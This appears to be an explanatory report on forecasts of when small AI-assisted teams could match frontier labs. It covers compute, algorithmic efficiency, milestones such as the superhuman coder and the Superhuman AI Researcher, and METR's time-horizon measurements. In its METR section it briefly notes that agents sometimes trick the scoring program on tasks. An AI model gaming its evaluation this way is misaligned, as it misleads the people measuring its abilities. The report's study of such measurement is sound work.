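# Forecasts of when AI-assisted small teams could match frontier AI labs

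## What would it mean for a small team to match a frontier lab?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of its time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Training these models has so far required enormous computing power and a staff of scarce specialists. AI agents, which are models that write and run code on their own for hours, now do a growing share of the specialists' work, so a much smaller group might be able to build comparable systems. Here, a small team means one with up to about a hundred people and less computing power than a frontier lab. Forecasters have published many estimates of when AI will automate AI research, most of them about the leading lab. Whether those estimates apply to small teams depends on what such a team would need and what counts as matching a frontier lab.

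### What goes into a frontier model

Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train models, run experiments and run AI agents. Training runs are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Training runs have since grown less than outsiders assumed, at least at Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so the FLOP count of a finished model understates the compute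 its developer needed.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, divides AI research work between two roles. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write the code, keep runs from crashing and build datasets. The scientists' skill at picking experiments and interpreting the results is often called research taste, and few people have much of it. Tom Davidson, who studies AI automation at the non-profit Forethought, puts the number of top researchers behind today's biggest innovations in the "double digits", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

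A small team would also need a frontier lab's methods, such as which designs hold up at scale, how to mix the data, and what to do when a run goes wrong. Much of this know-how is unwritten, and the leading labs guard it closely. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that such advances now spread mainly when employees change companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

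Data is the text, code, worked problems and practice tasks that a model learns from, and labs pay heavily for it. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) says that two data-labelling firms, Scale AI and Surge AI, each have revenues of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from big AI labs. Beren thinks that much of the progress credited to better algorithms actually comes from better data.

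The newest input is the labour of AI agents, which replaces some human labour but requires compute. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or about $22 an hour. However, humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Still, a small team could afford agents at that price, even though it could probably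 never recruit the researchers they stand in for.

Speeding up one input to AI progress speeds up overall progress by much less. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour needed to develop better algorithms, which also requires compute for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress, and larger training runs and more data account for the rest.

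### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of compute yields. It rises as methods and data improve. Pilz and colleagues write the relation as a chain. A developer invests *i* dollars, and the price performance of hardware, *f_h*, turns the dollars into a budget of *b* operations. Algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, turns the operations into performance *p*:

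b = f_h(i), p = f_a(b), and therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, so a fixed sum of money buys more performance each year. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text. Such measures are only a partial guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.

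Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so it measures hardware and ideas on one scale. A lab that trains with 10^25 FLOP, using methods four times as efficient as last year's, has 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute in last year's terms. Forecasters find the scale convenient because they can place future milestones on it. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the effective compute at which AI coders would become worth more to a lab than its human software engineers.

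A single multiplier hides how much an efficiency gain can depend on the size of the training run. Most of the efficiency gains of the past decade came from innovations that help more as training runs grow, according to MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites that research's finding that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at the far larger scales of real models, which nobody has tested directly, a team limited to small runs gains less from the same published idea than a lab with large ones.

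### Late arrival, fixed lag and parity

A small team might reach today's frontier at some later date (late arrival), trail the leaders by a steady number of months (fixed lag), or be at the frontier at the same time as the leaders (parity). These achievements differ greatly in difficulty.

GPT-2 shows how different matching a past frontier model can be from matching the current frontier. OpenAI trained it in 2019 on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. By January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's open-source project nanochat could train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 evaluations in about three hours, on a single machine with eight graphics chips, for about $73 (Karpathy, quoted in Willison 2026). The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Anyone with $73 can now match the frontier of 2019 but not that of 2026,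 because the improvements that made GPT-2 cheaper to train also let OpenAI do more with its much larger budget.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect (a given performance costs less over time) from a performance effect (a given budget buys more performance over time). If all developers have the same methods and hardware prices, performance depends only on budget, so a smaller developer eventually reaches any fixed level of performance but never catches up with a developer that spends more. A small team could still match the leaders if useful performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, where software passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and the leaders had almost no room left to improve. It could also match them if it had a method they lack.

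The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how far a small team would lag behind the leader. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, and the team has 1/*k* of the leader's training compute, it reaches that capability log *k* / log *g* years after the leader. The delay depends heavily on *g*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that *g* was 16 to 60 for 2023–2025, compared with an older estimate of about 3 for 2012–2023. With a tenth of the leader's compute, a team would be 2.1 years behind at the older rate and 7 to 10 months behind at the newer ones. With a thousandth, it would be 6.3 years behind at the older rate and 20 to 30 months behind at the newer ones. These figures ignore compute used for experiments and assume that *k* stays constant. If the leader's budget grows and the team's does not,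 the delay lengthens.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the natural place to look for evidence of a fixed lag. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The lag is steady only on average, and SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes cycles in which a frontier lab jumps ahead, then others reverse-engineer the advance and close the gap.

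The figure also depends on the index used and the direction of measurement. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated the gap for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Measured backwards, by how long ago the leaders were at the same level, the gap was 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index weighted towards agent and coding tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's broader index. Measured forwards, by how long after its release Chinese models will equal the leaders' best, the central estimate was 11 months, with a 90% interval of about 9 to 14. Moonshot is a poor stand-in for a small team, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. A hundred people with modest compute would presumably trail by more if they trained their own model from scratch.

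To reach parity, a team with less compute has to make up the whole difference through efficiency gains that the leaders do not share. Epoch AI observes that if a new technique helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution instead of a single date. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. There is a one-in-ten chance that the event comes before the 10th percentile date, and a one-in-ten chance that it comes after the 90th percentile date or never. Forecasters can describe uncertainty about quantities in the same way. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay on software progress is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) from 2-fold to 50-fold. Each end of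 that interval is a factor of five from the best guess, and uncertainty tends to have this shape when many unknowns multiply together.

Forecasts of when an event will happen usually have a long tail of late dates, because the event cannot happen before today but there is no limit on how late it can happen. Unknown obstacles also mostly cause delay. Toner and colleagues note that when nobody has yet seen a major bottleneck in automated research, it is hard to know whether none exists or whether one has not yet started to slow progress. A forecaster with an early median may therefore still give substantial probability to dates decades away, and the mean can fall well after the median.

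Percentiles from a model reflect only the uncertainty that its builders put into it. For example, in August 2026 the most aggressive model-based distribution from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. That November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based on METR's work at Anthropic, that the speed-up had reached 1.7-fold.

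Many forecasts also include a condition, such as "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This excludes futures in which governments or companies choose to hold development back, which makes the forecast date earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by a given date if there is no slowdown, a 10% chance if there is one, and a 20% chance of a slowdown. The overall chance by that date is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, so the forecaster's median without the condition is later than that date.

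A slowdown could help small teams reach parity sooner. If it bound only the leading labs, the frontier would stand still while others approached it. Anthropic worries about a pause that lets "the least cautious actors catch up". So a condition that brings the leading lab's milestone nearer may delay parity for a small team.

### The argument and its assumptions

The argument for expecting small teams at the frontier is that AI automates research work, so skilled people are no longer scarce, which lets more actors build frontier systems. Each step in this argument relies on an assumption.

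Saying that AI automates research work assumes that it automates all or nearly all of the job. If agents did 90% of the work instantly and people still did the other 10% at their old pace, the whole job would go at most ten times faster (Amdahl's law), and people able to do that last tenth would be as scarce as ever. The part left to people would most likely be research taste. Anthropic tested its models on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. The best model proposed a better next step 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude that could see how the session ended. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So the models' judgement is improving but is still well short of a good researcher's at their best.

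The argument that automation will make skill plentiful assumes that outsiders can get the same agents as the labs at a price they can afford. Toner and colleagues report that labs often use new models internally before release, and labs can also run many more copies than outsiders can. Anthropic expects that a 100-person company will increasingly be able to do the work of a 1,000-person one, but a 1,000-person lab can also use agents to get more done.

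The last step assumes that a shortage of people kept other actors out. If compute was the tighter limit, abundant skill changes little. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the automation start-up Mechanize, told Transformer that automating the research effort by itself would not bring enormous progress. Davidson, who takes the prospect of runaway progress more seriously, called limited compute the strongest objection to it. The step also leaves open whether small teams would reach parity with frontier labs or only arrive late. Late arrival is close to certain because falling costs make it happen even without automated research, but they are not enough to show that small teams would reach parity.

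The number of actors matters because each additional developer of a dangerous capability adds a chance of an accident or deliberate misuse, and because coordination gets harder as the group grows, as Pilz and colleagues argue. A pause in development, for example, would require every lab at or near the frontier to stop and to verify that the others had stopped.

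## Which milestones do forecasters predict, and would a small team benefit from them?

Most forecasts of automated AI research give a date for a milestone, which is a level of AI ability defined by a test. Changing the test can change the date considerably. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra points out on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, switching to another definition can double or triple their median wait. Most of the tests also concern only the leading lab, so a small team cannot infer its own prospects from the date alone.

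### Coding milestones

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional leading lab, OpenBrain, that automates its own research during 2027. The turning point in the story is the superhuman coder, which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines by what a company can do with 5% of its compute budget. The company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must, on average, finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer would need. The agents must also be able to work in any field the company's researchers know.

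The definition covers running experiments but not thinking of them or ranking them. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expected that elite human scientists would still choose the experiments and interpret the results while managing large teams of agents. Coding is easier to automate than research decisions because examples of code are plentiful and programs are easier to check. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but algorithmic progress only about 5 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results.

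In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* switched to a less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). An AI is an AC if a present-day lab that gave it 5% of the lab's compute and removed every human coder would move as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues described the milestone more simply as the point when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI coders therefore only have to match the human coders' total output, whereas superhuman coders had to outnumber the human coders 30 to 1 and each work 30 times as fast as the best of them.

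Human coders might still have plenty to do once there is an AC. The test compares a lab with only AI coders to one with only human coders, and a lab with both could easily do better than either. As with the superhuman coder, people would also have to choose the experiments, unless the AI were good at that too. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be as good as the best human researchers, because nobody can reliably predict which skills will be hardest to automate.

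### Research milestones

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies the same kind of comparison to research as a whole. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he defines "AI R&D parity" as the point at which the leading AI company would do better to fire everyone who can program or has done machine learning research than to go back to the AI of 2020. He borrows the idea of parity from Cotra. In early 2026, his median date for this milestone was early 2031.

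Cotra expects people to remain better than AI at many important subtasks when parity first arrives, so firing them would do real damage. Greenblatt uses "full automation" for a later stage, when firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. Cotra calls a still later stage "supremacy", when removing people would increase output. Chess has already reached that stage, because a human partner adds expense to a chess computer without improving its play.

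The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a harder test than parity because it compares AI with better people. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They described a company as having a SAR when it would choose its AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the April 2025 version, a SAR had to be 30 times as fast as the best researcher and run in 30 times as many copies. The AI Futures Project dropped both numbers in December 2025. A SAR now has to match the research taste a lab would have if all its researchers were as good as its best one, using 1% of the lab's compute. It must also qualify as an AC using 5%. The allowance for coding is larger because labs put more human labour into coding than into choosing experiments.

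A SAR can do all AI software research without people, including choosing experiments. People would still have to raise money, get chips and build data centres. Greenblatt has a separate, later milestone for physical work, including mining, construction and manufacturing.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the AI Futures Project's test, the AI gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and must then be able to automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. It must be able to do any tenth of these jobs at once using half of the AI compute in the United States. Greenblatt worries that this test is slightly weaker than the project intended, so he adds the condition that an employer would prefer the AI to the top human expert in any important research field, as long as the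 work needs no physical handling.

### A team with one hundredth of the compute

Most of these definitions combine the quality of an AI's work with the number of copies a lab can run. Anyone with access to the model gets the same quality, but the number of copies they can run depends on their compute. TED-AI is less tied to a lab than the others because it compares the AI with experts in general rather than with a lab's own staff. It still assumes a big company's resources, however.

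Anthropic had computing power equal to about 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Suppose that a lab with that much compute has 1,000 research engineers and has just built a model that barely qualifies as a superhuman coder. Suppose also that a team of a hundred people, 50 of them engineers, has obtained the same model and has a hundredth of the lab's compute. (The staff numbers are invented.) Even this team is rich by most standards, since its 12,000 chips would cost about $240 million at the 2026 price of roughly $20,000 per H100-equivalent projected in Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). *Compute Forecast* also projected that the leading lab would use about 35% of its compute for experiments by the end of 2027, and the table applies that share to both the lab and the team.

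| | Frontier lab | Small team |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 1,200,000 | 12,000 |
| Research engineers | 1,000 | 50 |
| 5% of compute | 60,000 | 600 |
| Agents that this 5% can run | 30,000 | 300 |
| Agents per engineer | 30 | 6 |
| Compute for experiments (35%) | 420,000 | 4,200 |

The small team fails the test on the number of copies. Its agents are as fast and skilled as the lab's, but 5% of its compute runs only six of them per engineer. To reach 30 per engineer, it would need 1,500 agents, which would take 25% of its compute. It could also reach 30 with its current 300 agents by firing 40 of its 50 engineers. Since that wouldn't help it build more, passing the test is a poor measure of how much a team can build.

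The same team would easily pass the Automated Coder test, because its 300 agents, each 30 times as fast as a top engineer, would far outproduce 50 human coders. A small team might even pass with a weaker model than the lab would need, because its own coders are probably less productive than the lab's. Similarly, a group of mediocre researchers would reach AI R&D parity early if the AI is compared with the team's own staff, but this would only show that the AI is better than they are.

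The team would not be short of coding labour in absolute terms either. In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30-fold. One hundredth of that workforce would equal 500 of these sped-up coders, or 15,000 at normal speed if the work could be divided perfectly. By comparison, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* puts the entire workforce of each American frontier lab, before automation, in the single-digit thousands.

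An experiment that occupies 4,200 chips for a day would use all the compute the team has set aside for research, while the lab could run a hundred such experiments at once. The AI Futures Project expects further gains in coding to matter less as a lab runs short of compute for experiments. If so, the lab's extra 29,700 agents are worth much less to it than its extra chips. OpenBrain's huge workforce makes its algorithmic progress only 4 times as fast and its overall progress about twice as fast.

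Some research needs few chips. Greenblatt lists writing a faster version of an experiment to a precise specification, building internal software tools, and testing different prompts against a benchmark that is cheap to run. A small team with good agents could do these about as well as a lab. But he thinks most machine learning research at AI companies is either expensive to evaluate or requires considerable judgement.

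A SAR would supply the judgement. The small team has more to gain from this than the lab, because the lab already employs people with excellent research taste. At the same two chips per agent, 1% of the team's compute would run 60 AI researchers, surely enough to plan the experiments that 4,200 chips can handle. Even a superhuman coder might help choose experiments, since Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first one would have at least the research taste of a median frontier researcher. Better choices would help both the team and the lab get more from their compute, which is scarcer for the team.

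### The internal, purchase and open-weight dates

So far the example has assumed that the team gets the lab's model on the day the lab finishes it. In practice a milestone has three dates: when a lab reaches it internally, when outsiders can buy access to a model that good, and when someone releases an open-weight model that good. Forecasts normally give the internal date. Lifland and Jurkovic, for example, forecast when the leading company would develop a superhuman coder "internally". A small team benefits only once it can buy access to such a model or use an open-weight one.

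Small teams may not have to wait long to buy access to a model that a lab is already using. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that public models trail internal ones by 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. But that average may not predict how a lab would handle a model that speeds up its own research. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain releases a model in late 2026 that is ten times cheaper than its best one. By January 2027 it has a much better model, which it withholds partly because the model looks dangerous and partly to concentrate on research. When OpenBrain develops the superhuman coder in March, it plans to keep it in-house for the foreseeable future. A forecast of March 2027 would therefore be correct for OpenBrain, even though outsiders would not benefit from the superhuman coder that month.

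The superhuman coder test uses what the agents cost the lab to run, but a small team would pay whatever the lab charges. Rented agents do run on the seller's chips, which leaves the team's own chips free for experiments. Running 300 agents around the clock would cost about $58 million a year at $22 an hour each, the rate in Anthropic's supervision project. Agents good enough to count as superhuman coders might cost much more or much less.

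Unlike a rented model, an open-weight model is one the team can modify and no seller can withdraw, but the team has to supply the hardware. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues suspected that the true gap was longer, because a four-month gap implied that some Chinese model should already have matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and they thought that none had.

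If both average gaps held, an open-weight superhuman coder would appear a little over five months after the leading lab had one. If algorithmic progress ran at 5 times its normal pace, the lab would make more than two years of normal progress in that time. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for getting from a superhuman coder to a SAR was under four months, so the lab could have a SAR before the open-weight coder came out. The median path from superhuman coder to superintelligence is slower in the AI Futures Project's later model, which would give outsiders more time.

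A small team would gain most from access to a SAR, but a lab may be less willing to sell a SAR than any other model. Customers could use it to build competing models, and serving them would take chips away from the lab's own research. Theft could get around the lab's reluctance, and Lifland and colleagues warned in November 2026 that if a lab trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. That would help a government, but it would help a small team only if the thief shared the model. A small team could get an open-weight SAR only if some developer built or stole one and then gave it away.

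## What do trends in task length say about machine learning engineering?

Many forecasts of the coding milestones start from METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's critique of the measure, *Against the METR graph*.

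A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human expert 40 hours, not to how long an AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks that a computer can score. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer less than a minute, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a collection of software, cybersecurity, machine learning and reasoning tasks that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. The remaining seven are RE-Bench's machine learning tasks, each eight hours long.

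METR then timed people on the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

Next METR runs each AI model on the tasks, now six times per task, and reviews the runs for cases where the agent tricked the scoring program. It fits a curve to the results that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

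log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. A more able model has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% success the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β), which is shorter.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. A model that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would then complete 8-hour tasks 80% of the time. If the same curve held up to 99% success, the model's 99% horizon would be about 12 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them accurately. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on the shape of the curve. The curve has only two parameters,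 so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately, and a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR acknowledged in January 2026.

A model with a 50% success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it repeatedly would therefore increase the share of these tasks a user could complete from half to about two thirds at most.

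Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### The machine learning tasks in RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, is the part of the suite that most resembles a frontier lab's work. Each task is to make an improvement that a program can measure, such as speeding up a fine-tuning script, writing a fast routine for a graphics chip, or using small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one. In the original paper, Wijk and colleagues compared human experts with the best agents of the time. When both had two hours in total, the agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents improved quickly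 at first but gained much less from extra time than people did.

These tasks have little weight in the headline numbers. METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 157 HCAST tasks, 66 sub-minute steps and only five RE-Bench tasks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Some of the HCAST tasks also involve machine learning, but the horizon mainly measures general software work. Applying it to machine learning engineering assumes that AI skills in the two areas improve together.

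In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Newer models seem to help more with this kind of engineering, but the pilot covered only one task, and a comparison between two models doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

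### How the doubling time fell

Kwa and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace in 2024. That August, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days so far in 2025, down from 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

The tasks behind METR's original estimate were getting too easy. Most took people eight hours or less, which METR gave as a reason for building Time Horizon 1.1. The new version, released in January 2026, added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. It also gave a faster trend. *METR Time Horizons* describes a change from about 3.3-fold growth a year to about 10-fold. A doubling time of four months, the figure in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, would mean 8-fold growth a year.

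The longer suite soon became too easy to measure new models precisely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours late that year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Cotra, who works at METR, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could do nearly every task in the suite. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

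METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026, reports results on an expanded set of tasks. The additions include more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

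A rough check supports the new figure. Task length at the frontier rose from 50 minutes to 40 hours in about 20 months, which is 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. At the old rate of one every seven months, the same increase would have taken until mid-2028.

The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and labs could no longer increase that share so quickly. The November figures show no slowdown yet. Epoch AI also found that AI progress had accelerated on several measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics. Like METR's tasks, problems in these fields have answers that a computer can check, and labs can use reinforcement learning most easily on such problems.

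### From a work week to a work year

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the time until it reaches a target is

t = d × log₂(target / current).

If the current horizon is 40 hours and the target is 2,000 hours, about one work year, the horizon has to grow 50-fold, or 5.64 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 20 months, until July 2028 if the count starts in November 2026. At seven months per doubling, it takes a little over 39 months, until early 2030.

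If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it is now 8 hours and would have to double 2.3 times to reach the current 50% horizon of 40 hours.

A faster-than-exponential trend would instead bring the frontier to 2,000 hours sooner. The table shows how long that would take if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, compared with steady doubling.

| Success rate and trend | Months, if the first doubling takes 3.6 | Months, if the first doubling takes 7 |
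|---|---|---|
| 50%, steady doubling | 20.3 | 39.5 |
| 80%, steady doubling | 28.7 | 55.8 |
| 50%, each doubling 10% shorter | 16.1 | 31.4 |
| 80%, each doubling 10% shorter | 20.4 | 39.8 |

The stricter success rate and the mild acceleration happen to cancel almost exactly. The doubling time matters more than either, since raising it from 3.6 to 7 months nearly doubles every figure.

The 10% is a guess. With 20%, the work-year horizon would arrive in about 13 months from the faster starting rate, and the formula would give an infinite horizon after 18 months. Past data cannot settle which curve is right. For models released up to early 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible curves to the newer data and finds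 that they match the past about equally well while giving very different forecasts. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. If they are ten times too long, reaching a work year at 80% would take 12 months longer at the current doubling time.

So far, horizons have grown faster than the extrapolations predicted. Kwa and colleagues projected a horizon of one work month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), widened this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A work month is about two doublings from 40 hours, so at the current rate the horizon would reach it in mid-2027.

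A work-year horizon may be impossible to confirm directly. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a single year-long task would require about 8,000 hours of paid work. That is more than three times the 2,529 hours of human attempts used for the entire original task suite. Researchers would have to rely almost entirely on estimates of how long tasks take people, rather than timing them.

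### From test tasks to real research

METR designed its tasks to be self-contained and precisely specified so that people and AI agents would start on equal terms. Real projects depend on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code. To see how much this context matters, Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. By that ratio, a task rated at 40 hours might take an experienced insider two to eight hours. METR therefore compares its timings to the work of a new hire or a freelancer.

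The same team rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and clean ones. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. If messiness only shortens the horizon by a constant factor, it delays a given ability on real work by a fixed number of months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold shorter horizon means a delay of about one year.

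Data from inside the labs suggest that the handicap is bigger than that and growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates METR-style horizons from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index and compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 1, 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on the METR trend.

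Part of that gap comes from Naam's extrapolation. A 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, not 26.7, though that is still 40 times as long as 12 minutes. The 80% threshold also matters, because some of the tasks that employees give an AI may be impossible, an objection that Naam addresses. If more than a fifth were impossible, no AI could reach 80% at any task length. Four months of data from one company are also too little to establish a growth rate. Even so, the internal figures come from the kind of work that forecasters want to predict, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite.

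Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks in METR's November update that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Labs need evaluations to tell which experiments improved a model, so designing them is part of AI research.

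Models are getting better at evaluation design, though. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The formula needs a doubling time, which can't be calculated without a trend.

### Do agents run out of easy improvements?

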